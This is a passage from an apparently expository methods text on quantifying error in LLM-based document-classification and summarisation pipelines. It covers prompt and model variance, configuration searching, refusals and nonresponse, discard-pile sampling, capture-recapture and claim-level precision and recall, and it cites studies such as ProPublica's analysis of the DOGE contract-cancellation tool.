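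Suppose a pilot on the complaint letters gives variances of 0.07 for documents, 0.005 for document × prompt, 0.015 for document × model and 0.015 for the remainder. The standard deviation of the shares is 0.5 percentage points across prompts and 1 point across models, and the prompt × model term is negligible. The naive margin below includes only the terms that shrink with more documents.

| Letters | Prompts × models | Calls | Naive 95% margin | Full 95% margin |
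|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × 1 | 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 1 × 1 | 100,000 | ±0.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3 × 3 | 9,000 | ±1.7 points | ±2.1 points |
| 100,000 | 3 × 3 | 900,000 | ±0.2 points | ±1.3 points |

Reading 1,000 random letters with nine configurations gives a slightly more precise estimate than reading the whole archive with one, at less than a tenth of the cost. The naive margin also differs most from the full margin when the company reads the most letters.

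The model variance is the weak point of such a calculation, because a pilot rarely includes many models. With only three, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between models runs from about half to more than six times the estimate, assuming the differences are normally distributed. Messing found the same design improvements with a small pilot as with a run 4.5 times larger, but choosing between designs takes less precision than setting a margin of error.

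Messing's model doesn't capture interactions between the system that produces a text and the judge that scores it. Similarly, a company that tries three classifiers on the same extracted records in the complaint pipeline will miss any variation from the extraction stage. Five stages with three possible models each have 243 combinations, too many to run in full. The company could instead draw ten complete configurations at random and run each from start to finish on the same sample of letters. The spread of the ten shares would reflect variation from every stage, but it wouldn't show which stage was responsible.

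### How much the naive interval leaves out

In one application, Messing used three models as judges of whether 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark were safe, with five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The document × judge term accounted for about 44% of the total variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. This means the judges disagreed mainly about which responses were safe, rather than about how many were safe.

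The document × judge term accounts for 44% of the variance of single answers, but its contribution to the variance of the final score shrinks as the benchmark grows. Messing projects that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance of the final score by 38.7%. Since doubling halves every term that depends on the number of documents, those terms must make up about 77% of that variance, and the other 23% would remain however large the benchmark became. The percentages also depend on the statistical scale. Because the judges rated 94% of responses safe, fitting the same data with a logistic model raises the share of the document × judge term from 44% to 87%.

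Averaging over three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single configuration. Using all five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as a single configuration and reduce the error by only another 3%. This casts doubt on the defaults Camuffo and colleagues recommend for single labels: three to five prompts, 20 repetitions and two models. Unless the texts are borderline and a model often changes its answer on them, it would be better to replace most of the repetitions with runs on a third or fourth model.

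According to Messing, naive standard errors were 43% too small on the safety benchmark and 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The effect on coverage is clearest in a simulation based on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. The target was the average over the study's three judges and five prompts, not the human votes, so the 78% measures how well one configuration predicts the others.

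Messing separately compared the labels with human judgments. When the judges scored each answer on a five-point scale, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they compared the two answers directly, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. In an audit of how favourably chatbots describe countries' institutions, single configurations matched the majority of nine human raters 66% to 84% of the time, with a mean of 76.3%. Averaging over configurations gave 80%. The best single configuration did better than that, but nobody could have identified it without the human ratings.

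The result also depends on which choices the analyst considers reasonable. On MMLU, one of Messing's five prompts didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. If Messing had kept it and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the final score.

### This archive or future letters

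Whether the document term belongs in the margin of error depends on the research question. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of questions that the set represents.

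NIST's *New Report* summarizes a report that uses data on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to the summary, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

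The same choice arises with the complaint archive. If a manager wants to know what share of these 100,000 letters describe a hazard, the set is fixed and the document term drops out. To predict the share for next year's letters, the manager has to include that term and assume that those letters will be similar. The choice hardly matters here, because with 100,000 letters the document term is tiny and the margin is ±2.2 points either way. The prompt and model terms apply to both questions.

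The NIST report also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On one, word problems about simple tables, the results for each question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, questions about logical validity, the results for each question varied more. In a document pipeline, a majority vote over several runs can correct an occasional error on a letter that the model usually reads correctly, but it will repeat the error on a letter that the model misreads every time.

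### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of configuration changes a study's conclusion. The "hacking" in the title refers to such choices, whether honest or deliberate. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels gave a statistically significant difference where the human labels didn't, or the reverse, or if both gave significant differences in opposite directions.

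| Source of labels | False effect found | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it equals half the sum of the other three columns. By this measure, the smallest models' labels were hardly better than random ones. Even when the strongest models reached the right conclusion, their effect size estimates were off by about 40% on average.

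Someone who searched for a combination of model and prompt that gave a desired answer would usually find one. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false one. For 98% of the real effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68%, at least one gave a significant result in the opposite direction. These figures describe a determined search, since each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. An honest analyst using GPT-4o would have reversed only about 4% of real effects. But even a small search matters when the goal is to estimate a share. If the shares from different combinations have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a company that tries ten and reports the highest will overstate the average by about 1.5 points.

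For the 31% figure, Baumann and colleagues count a result as wrong when it crosses the 5% significance threshold, which a small change can cause if the result was already borderline. Near the threshold, the risk of a false effect approached 70%. Errors were still common for hypotheses far from the threshold, so borderline cases don't explain all of the risk. Some of it also comes from having too little data. When they replaced the model labels with 1,000 human labels, which were correct by definition, the overall risk was still about 20%. The models they tested are also old as of late 2026.

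Larger models reduced the risk, with diminishing returns. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Using only 100 human labels, with no model labels, kept false effects to around 10%, but a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false effects, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 points.

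Careful prompting seemed to help very little. In a regression predicting which conclusions would be wrong, the level of detail in the prompt and the use of examples together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. But the regression explained only 15% of the variation, and it held labelling performance constant, which excludes the main way a better prompt would help. Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their configurations in advance and report the results from all of them, which makes a deliberate search for a desired result harder to hide.

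### When all the models agree

The main objection to this approach is that when models share a mistake, their estimates agree and so look precise. Messing accepts this and asks for outside ground truth, noting that a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete estimates.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils. Trained human raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44 on social studies essays. When eight language models scored the same essays, the effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight were positive and statistically significant, so a researcher without the human scores would have seen a robust finding with some doubt about its size. Averaging the eight effects would still have given a result well below the human one. Choosing the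 model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, would not have solved the problem either, because that model gave only a modest effect.

In the second case, the reruns did reveal a problem. A study of Russian state television had found that the news linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. With labels from eight models, some estimates supported this finding and two went in the opposite direction. Labels from different sources, including the original human coders, differed on 29% to 66% of news items. Disagreement between configurations is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the question is ambiguous.

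Human labels also depend on who produces them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that an earlier study compared several language models with a single pool of human coders, and that separately recruited pools might have varied as much as the models did. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that much of the disagreement isn't error. The three of them labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same texts with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two coders. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them.

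The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the humans. In those seven studies, two randomly drawn model answers differed 7.5% of the time when the humans were unanimous about a text and 25% of the time when they were divided. For one task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models. A company whose models disagree about many letters should therefore check its definition of a hazard before it looks for a better model.

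Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two findings are compatible because Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within a study, while Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks and had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. A good alpha, like a good kappa, doesn't guarantee a correct total.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving the task to two additional human annotators. If the humans and the model each make a certain type of error on 20% of texts, the method attributes half of the model's errors to the difficulty of the task and half to the model. The method uses only the error rates, so the split would be the same whether the humans and the model misread the same texts or different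 ones.

Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among the models to bound the share of texts that are a yes. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. Suppose the models unanimously mark 9% of the complaint letters yes and 85% no, and disagree on the other 6%. If disagreement identifies the ambiguous letters, the share lies between 9% and 15%. Disagreement identifies them imperfectly, so people also judge a random subset of letters for ambiguity, and the analyst uses their judgments to adjust the bounds.

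The basic version of these bounds assumes that the label on every unambiguous letter is correct, and a mistake shared by all the models violates that assumption. If half of the disputed letters describe hazards and the models all missed another 4,000 letters that clearly describe hazards, the true share is 16%, which is above the upper bound.

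## Searching for what the pipeline never read

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code. The program was a small pipeline that sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model, which extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. A second call, given only the same opening pages, classified the contract as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, or not. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

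In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica and the experts it consulted described faults that belong to several categories of survey error.

| Fault | Category |
|---|---|
| The model never saw anything after the first 10,000 characters | Nonresponse: the later pages gave no answers |
| The program sometimes used an outdated version of a contract | Coverage: the wrong document entered |
| The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 | Mostly measurement: it often picked an irrelevant number from the page |
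| The model marked a contract for maintaining patient lifts as cancellable, although every extracted field read "not found" | Nonresponse, which a measurement error then turned into a yes |
| The prompt spared "direct patient care" without adequately defining it, and the model flagged office internet service | Specification |

Anyone who sorted the output by value could have noticed the $34 million contracts, which add up to about $37 billion, but nothing in the output showed that pages had gone unread. The prompt also asked for contracts related to diversity programmes, and the model flagged very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages of a contract are very unlikely to mention such work, but a reader could have concluded from the low count that the department had few such contracts.

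Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and said he would never recommend acting directly on the code's output. He said he knew others would vet the list, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. The department called the review "a commonsense precedent" and said it cancels contracts only after multiple reviews by its employees. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, though this doesn't show how many of the cancellations were mistakes.

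Vetting can remove false alarms from a list, but it finds contracts the tool wrongly passed over only if staff also examine the unflagged ones, which Lavingia had placed below the flagged ones. The department says it is reviewing all its contracts, which would catch both kinds of mistake, but the tool would then save little work. Nobody can calculate a coverage rate without knowing the total number of contracts, which the department gives as 76,000 and Lavingia as 90,000.

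*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes the same limit in lawyers' review of AI-drafted documents. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the draft points to a precedent that the model missed. Williams contrasts this with the review of evidence before a trial, where lawyers search a fixed set of documents and so can estimate what share of the relevant ones they found. A company's archive is also a fixed set, so the company can make the same estimate for letters that its pipeline discarded, but not for letters that never reached the archive.

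### How often a model gives no usable answer

Models usually give a usable answer on ordinary text. In Baumann and colleagues' labelling tasks, most combinations of model and task produced almost no unusable output, but one very small model failed on 34% of the texts in a fake news task. Failures can also be common in large projects with better models. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked other models' output, and validation failures left 9.7% of about 193,000 items without a label.

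Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes/no judgments on computer code, online comments and meals. A script could not turn 5,965 of the 84,088 replies (7.1%) into a yes or a no. Qwen3 30B, which failed on 28% of its replies, and Claude Opus 4.6, which failed on 22%, accounted for about two thirds of these failures. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 0.05%. Qwen and Claude often gave long conditional replies, such as "This depends on ...", so a capable model can have a high nonresponse rate because it qualifies its answers.

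*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, counts failures by cause. Each model had 600 attempts.

| Model | Blocked by a content filter | Connection failed | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 attempts that passed the filter, so its failures reflect the filter rather than its ability. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 questions posed formally but accepted some of those posed in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, did not have this problem. A failure rate measured with one model and one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to another pipeline's, so a company has to count its own failures.

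### Failures cluster in particular documents

The error in an estimated share depends on which documents fail as well as how many. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how much harmful content the platform showed to test accounts in three countries. The model refused about 1.1% of the videos. Among videos found by keyword search, it refused 4.8% of the results for nudity but almost none for gambling. These rates rest on only 23 refusals, but the pattern is plausible and means the study undercounts the most explicit material.

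More videos were lost before the model stage than through refusals. The sample contained 6,068 videos, but only about 5,300 reached the model, apparently because the others were no longer available. If TikTok had removed some of them for breaking its rules, this 13% loss could bias the result more than the refusals did.

Filters also react to injuries. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of the emotions that images evoke, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked pictures of accident victims and severe cuts as well as sexual images. A complaint about a dangerous product that includes a photograph of a burned hand is therefore more likely to trigger such a filter than one about a late delivery. Harmless text can trigger filters too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of a set of Wikipedia articles, mostly about US political figures,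 and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Filters in the same study also flagged descriptions of television police dramas as violent.

Sending documents in batches multiplies the loss. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), two of six providers refused some requests that contained hundreds of encyclopedia entries. A single unacceptable paragraph could block a request with 1,024 entries, and the error message didn't identify the paragraph. The researchers needed 105 calls to find one provider's triggers by repeatedly splitting the batch. If one complaint letter in 1,000 triggers a filter and the company sends letters 100 at a time, it will lose about 10% of them. Most of the lost letters would be harmless ones that shared a batch with a trigger, so the loss would be larger but less selective than if the company sent each letter separately.

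Counting refusals is itself a classification task. In a study of bias, *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a script flagged 67 responses as refusals, mainly by searching for typical phrases. Hand-checking confirmed 63, all from one model, while the other four were real answers that contained such a phrase. People checked only the flagged responses, so the 94% precision does not measure how many refusals the script missed.

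Some nonresponse looks like an ordinary answer, as with the patient lifts. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested what models do when a text doesn't contain the information they are asked for. When the text named a famous person but didn't give their occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. Such an answer may be correct, but it doesn't come from the document. If a letter mentions only "my X200 kettle", a model that remembers a recall of the X200 might similarly mark the letter as a hazard. The company can test for this by replacing the product's name with an invented one. It can also offer "not stated" as an answer and count those responses separately, although a model may still guess.

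### Sampling the discard pile

The selection stage can lose far more than the later ones. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) tested models on choosing papers for research reviews, and 46 of 54 runs missed more than half of the relevant papers. Those models are old now, but a company would have to check its own selection stage to know whether it does better.

Suppose the company received 180,000 items of mail. Its selection stage passed on the 100,000 letters of the running example and discarded 80,000 items as spam, duplicates or letters about other firms' products. Staff could read all 100,000 letters and still not know how many of the discards are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two archives that are identical except that none of the discarded items is relevant in one, and all of them are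 in the other. A procedure that uses labels only from the selected items receives the same data from both archives. Any upper limit it gives on the number of relevant discards must be valid for both, so it has to allow for every discard being relevant.

Lawyers who search large document collections therefore read a random sample of the discards. If the company's staff read 400 of the 80,000 discarded items and find four hazard letters about its products, the estimated rate is 1%, or about 800 missed letters. The 95% interval runs from about 220 to just over 2,000. The selected letters include 10,000 hazard letters, so the selection stage's sensitivity is probably about 93% (10,000/10,800), but it could be as low as 83% (10,000/12,000).

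A pile can contain relevant items even if a random sample of it has none. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the probability that *n* random items include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same limit applied to the ChatGPT test conversations. If staff find no relevant letters in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the pile is relevant. In a pile of 80,000 letters, up to about 800 could still be relevant.

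| Items read, none relevant | Upper limit on the relevant share | Possible misses among 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 4,000 |
| 149 | 2% | 1,600 |
| 299 | 1% | 800 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 400 |

Choosing which items to read more cleverly can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of labels needed to rule out *m* missed items grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by *m*. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 relevant letters remain among 80,000 takes a simple random sample of about 2,360 letters, none of them relevant. By their formula, any method that gives the same confidence and succeeds at least 95% of the time when nothing is missing must read at least 720 letters on average. A model that ranks the discards by how likely they are to be relevant may find missed letters faster, but the company still has to do this reading if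 it wants a guarantee.

The share of relevant letters that the selection stage found also depends on how many relevant letters it passed to the next stage, which the company usually has to estimate. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Readers find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 selected ones and none in a sample of 300 discarded ones. From these samples, they can be 95% confident only that the filter caught at least 85% of the relevant sentences.

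Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of the heat that cities release. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to screen 3,035 papers by title and abstract. A second pass over 2,497 rejected papers recovered 25 relevant ones. The team checked a random 150 of the 2,343 papers still rejected. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant, which put the upper limit on that group's miss rate at about 4%. None of the 60 medium-confidence rejections was relevant either, but nine had needed a closer look, so the team reviewed the rest of that group and found 12 relevant papers. Finding these 12 is consistent with the rule of three, since finding none in 60 allows for a miss rate of up to 5%.

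A sample that covers some groups of excluded items more heavily than others needs weights. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the review. The raw rate was 5.7%, but the sample deliberately overrepresented rare reasons for exclusion. Weighting lowered the estimate to 4.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. This implied about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 that nobody had reread, so the screening had kept an estimated 98.6% of the eligible papers that the database searches returned. According to the review, this figure does not cover papers the searches never returned.

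### A second search by another route

A team needs a second search method to find documents that its pipeline never retrieved. Li and colleagues followed the reference lists of the papers they had already accepted, paying particular attention to work from before 2000, which often uses different terms. This added 47 papers, more than the 37 they recovered from their rejected records. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing research, found 54 studies in databases and another 29 through a citation search. The databases therefore supplied at most 65% of the relevant studies.

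Capture–recapture estimates how many documents both searches missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals, and census offices use it to estimate how many people they failed to count. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of relevant documents that the two searches found, and *C* the number found by both. If the searches are independent, the first finds the same share of the second's documents as of all relevant documents. Then *C*/*B* equals *A*/total, so

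estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose 10,000 hazard letters exist, and each search finds 5,500 of them. If the searches are independent, about 3,025 letters appear in both, and the formula gives the correct total of 10,000.

Now suppose half of the letters mention fire or injury openly and half only hint at it. Each search finds 90% of the open letters and 20% of the others, which again makes 5,500. The overlap rises to 4,250, and the estimate falls to about 7,100. Together the searches found 6,750 different letters, so the company would think it had missed about 370 when it had missed 3,250. Two searches that miss the same documents overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Searches that specialise in different documents, such as one in English and one in French, overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. Failing to recognise that two records are the same letter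 also makes it too high.

Using language models for both searches is a poor choice because they are likely to overlook the same indirect wording. A search of repair records or returned products would probably be more independent. Adding more models helps somewhat. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later GPT-5.4 run retained 13 of these, and a review of their titles and abstracts found that 11 were clearly irrelevant and two were worth reading in full. Nobody had checked the full texts of the records that every workflow rejected, so the overlap couldn't show how many were relevant.

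### Planting test documents

The company can also send in letters whose correct answers it knows. It could submit 300 invented hazard complaints by post, email and web form, track them through every stage, and remove them before calculating the total. If the pipeline marks 270 of them yes, its sensitivity for such letters is 90%, with a margin of about 3.4 percentage points. The company would also see which stage lost each of the other 30. If every web-form letter vanished, the company would learn that the form isn't connected to the archive, which no sample of the discard pile could show.

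Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a related test that uses altered copies of relevant items, such as paraphrases or texts with scanning errors. If the filter accepts one randomly chosen variant of each of 300 items, it misses at most about 1.2% of such variants, with 97.5% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of alteration tested, and the original items must be a random sample of all relevant items, not only those the filter selected. Altered copies of letters the pipeline has already found would make the test too easy, because the pipeline has already accepted their original wording.

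Letters the company knows about from lawsuits or a safety regulator avoid this problem, and they are written in real customers' language. But they are probably more serious and explicit than the average hazard letter, so a pipeline that finds them all could still miss many letters that only hint at danger.

### Worst-case bounds

For documents that are known to exist but have no answer, an overseer can calculate how much they could change the result. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which replaces a single estimate with the full range that the data allow. If *f* is the fraction of documents with an answer and *s* the share of yes answers among them, the true share lies between

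*f* × *s* and *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*)

The lower bound treats every missing answer as a no, and the upper bound treats each as a yes. In the running example, 92,000 letters got an answer, and 8,000 of these describe a hazard. If the classifier made no mistakes, the true share would lie between 8% (8,000 of 100,000) and 16% (16,000 of 100,000). The width of the range equals the fraction of answers missing, however many letters the company has.

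The bounds allow only for missing answers. With the classifier's mistakes left in, the pipeline marks 11,400 letters as "yes", and the same calculation gives a range of 11.4% to 19.4%, which excludes the true 10%. A company therefore has to correct for these mistakes before relying on the range.

Missing answers make comparisons more uncertain than single shares. If 8% of the answers are missing for both kettles and toasters, the difference between their hazard shares has a range 16 points wide. Temkit's study measured how much a run of earlier yes or no answers shifts a model's next judgment. The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations, but worst-case assumptions about the unreadable 7% of replies gave anything from −0.32 to −0.03. The effect stayed negative throughout that range, but its size became very uncertain. Saffari and Pierri made a similar calculation for refusals and unreadable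 answers and found that these moved their main figures by at most one to three points. They left out the unavailable videos, which were about ten times as numerous.

Assumptions about the missing letters narrow the range. The table again supposes that the classifier makes no mistakes, and the true share is 10%.

| What the company assumes or learns about the 8,000 missing letters | Range for the true share |
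|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0–16.0% |
| Hazards are at least as common as in answered letters | 8.7–16.0% |
| Hazards are one to three times as common | 8.7–10.1% |
| Hazards are one to two times as common | 8.7–9.4% |
| Hazards are equally common | 8.7% |
| Staff read 200 of them at random and find 50 hazards | 9.5–10.5% |

It is reasonable to assume that hazards are as common in the failed letters as in the rest if a server failed for an hour and the letters were in random order. The assumption would be hard to defend if the model refused the letters or they exceeded a length limit. The company can often test the assumption by running the failed letters again, and if they now succeed, the assumption is no longer needed.

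If a filter reacts to descriptions of injuries, it makes sense to assume that hazards are at least as common among the missing letters as among the rest. This assumption raises the lower bound only slightly. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) went much further and counted all 144 of the model's refusals as detections of hateful content, in effect using one end of the worst-case range as the estimate. The refusals of ordinary encyclopedia articles are a good reason to doubt that every refusal indicates hateful content.

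Assuming an upper limit on how common hazards are among the missing letters narrows the range most, but it is the riskiest assumption. In the example, hazards are 2.9 times as common among the missing letters as among the others, so a limit of three times gives a range that contains the true value, but a limit of two times does not. The company could base the limit on the longest letters that got an answer, but the missing letters may be more extreme.

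Reading 200 of the missing letters takes about seven hours and replaces most of these assumptions with evidence. Letters that staff can't read either should stay in the calculation as unknown. If 10% of the missing letters are unreadable, they widen the range by 0.8 points. When confidentiality rules prevent staff from reading the letters, the company can send them to a different model, since filters differ greatly between models. It should then report the second model's answers separately, because its error rates may differ from the first model's.

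## Claim-by-claim checks of written summaries

The complaint pipeline ends in a two-page written summary, which is all many managers will read. The summary has no single true value to compare it with, so its error can't be measured in percentage points, as the error in a share can. Evaluators therefore turn the prose into two counts.

For the first count, evaluators split the summary into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own, and compare every claim with the sources. For the second, they list the points the sources require the summary to make and check whether it makes each one.

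precision = claims the sources support / all claims in the text

recall = required points the text makes / all required points

If the company's report makes 40 claims and the letters support 38, its precision is 95%. If the report should cover 20 points from the letters and covers 12, its recall is 60%. Cutting every doubtful claim can raise precision but may lower recall, so neither figure means much alone.

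Recall is harder to measure than precision. To check precision, a reader starts with a short text and, if it has citations, can go straight to the relevant letters. Checking recall requires someone to know what the whole archive contains and decide which points are important enough that a summary must include them, and careful readers will disagree about which points those are.

### Invented and omitted sentences in medical notes

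Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured hallucinations and omissions in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. GPT-4 is now long out of date. They tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

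| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 | 286 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so although the omission rate is only a little over twice the invention rate, the notes had nine times as many omissions as inventions. The omission rate among relevant sentences must also be higher than 3.45%, because transcripts include greetings and small talk that no note should repeat. Asgari and colleagues stress that an invention was more likely than an omission to be serious, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for more than three times as many serious errors as inventions did.

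The doctors had to check nearly four times as many sentences to find the omissions as to find the invented statements. Checking the complaint report for omissions would mean comparing 100,000 letters with two pages.

The 1.47% rate is an average over 18 very different workflows. One of them extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, and it produced 54 of the 191 inventions. A version with a structured prompt and no extraction stage produced nine. The workflow with the extra stage also had more omissions (235 against 138), which fits the earlier experiments on information lost at handoffs. Other medical studies found much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a range from 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%.

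### Rates for current models

Vectara, an AI company, runs a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a supplied article. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

These rates appear to be shares of summaries that contain unsupported content, not shares of claims. If each summary makes ten claims and each faulty summary contains one unsupported claim, 0.65% to 1.9% of claims are unsupported. A model that writes longer summaries has more chances to make a mistake in each one, which could explain part of the newer models' poor results.

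A detection model makes these judgments, and detectors make mistakes too. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara says it built a second leaderboard because of the limitations of current detectors. The new leaderboard's judge draws on examples that people have labelled.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes a claim checker, tested two commercial checking models on 29,320 human-labeled claims. Each model approved about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. If 2% of the claims in a text are unsupported, a checker with those error rates will flag about 12% of all claims, and only about one in nine flagged claims will be unsupported. A count of flagged claims would therefore need the same correction as the share of hazard letters.

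### Which agent made the mistake

An unsupported claim in a final report could come from any stage. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes in three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several LLM agents search the web and write a long report with citations. Searchers shorten the pages they find, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

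Hirsch and colleagues judge each sentence only against the material that its author, a single agent, received. An LLM judge works through four questions and stops at the first no:

1. Do the agent's inputs support the sentence? If not, it is a hallucination.
2. Do the supporting passages have citations? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence have a citation of its own?
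4. Do its citations cover enough of the supporting passages?

On 50 sentences, the judge gave the same verdict as human annotators 76% of the time.

The team ran each system on 20 research questions. To score the agents, they applied this test to up to ten sentences per agent for each question. To trace errors, they took sentences in the final report that the cited sources did not support and tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had faithfully passed on what it received, they tested the agent that had supplied the passage, and continued backwards until an agent failed the test.

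| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
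| | Searcher, extracts | 6.4% | 0% |
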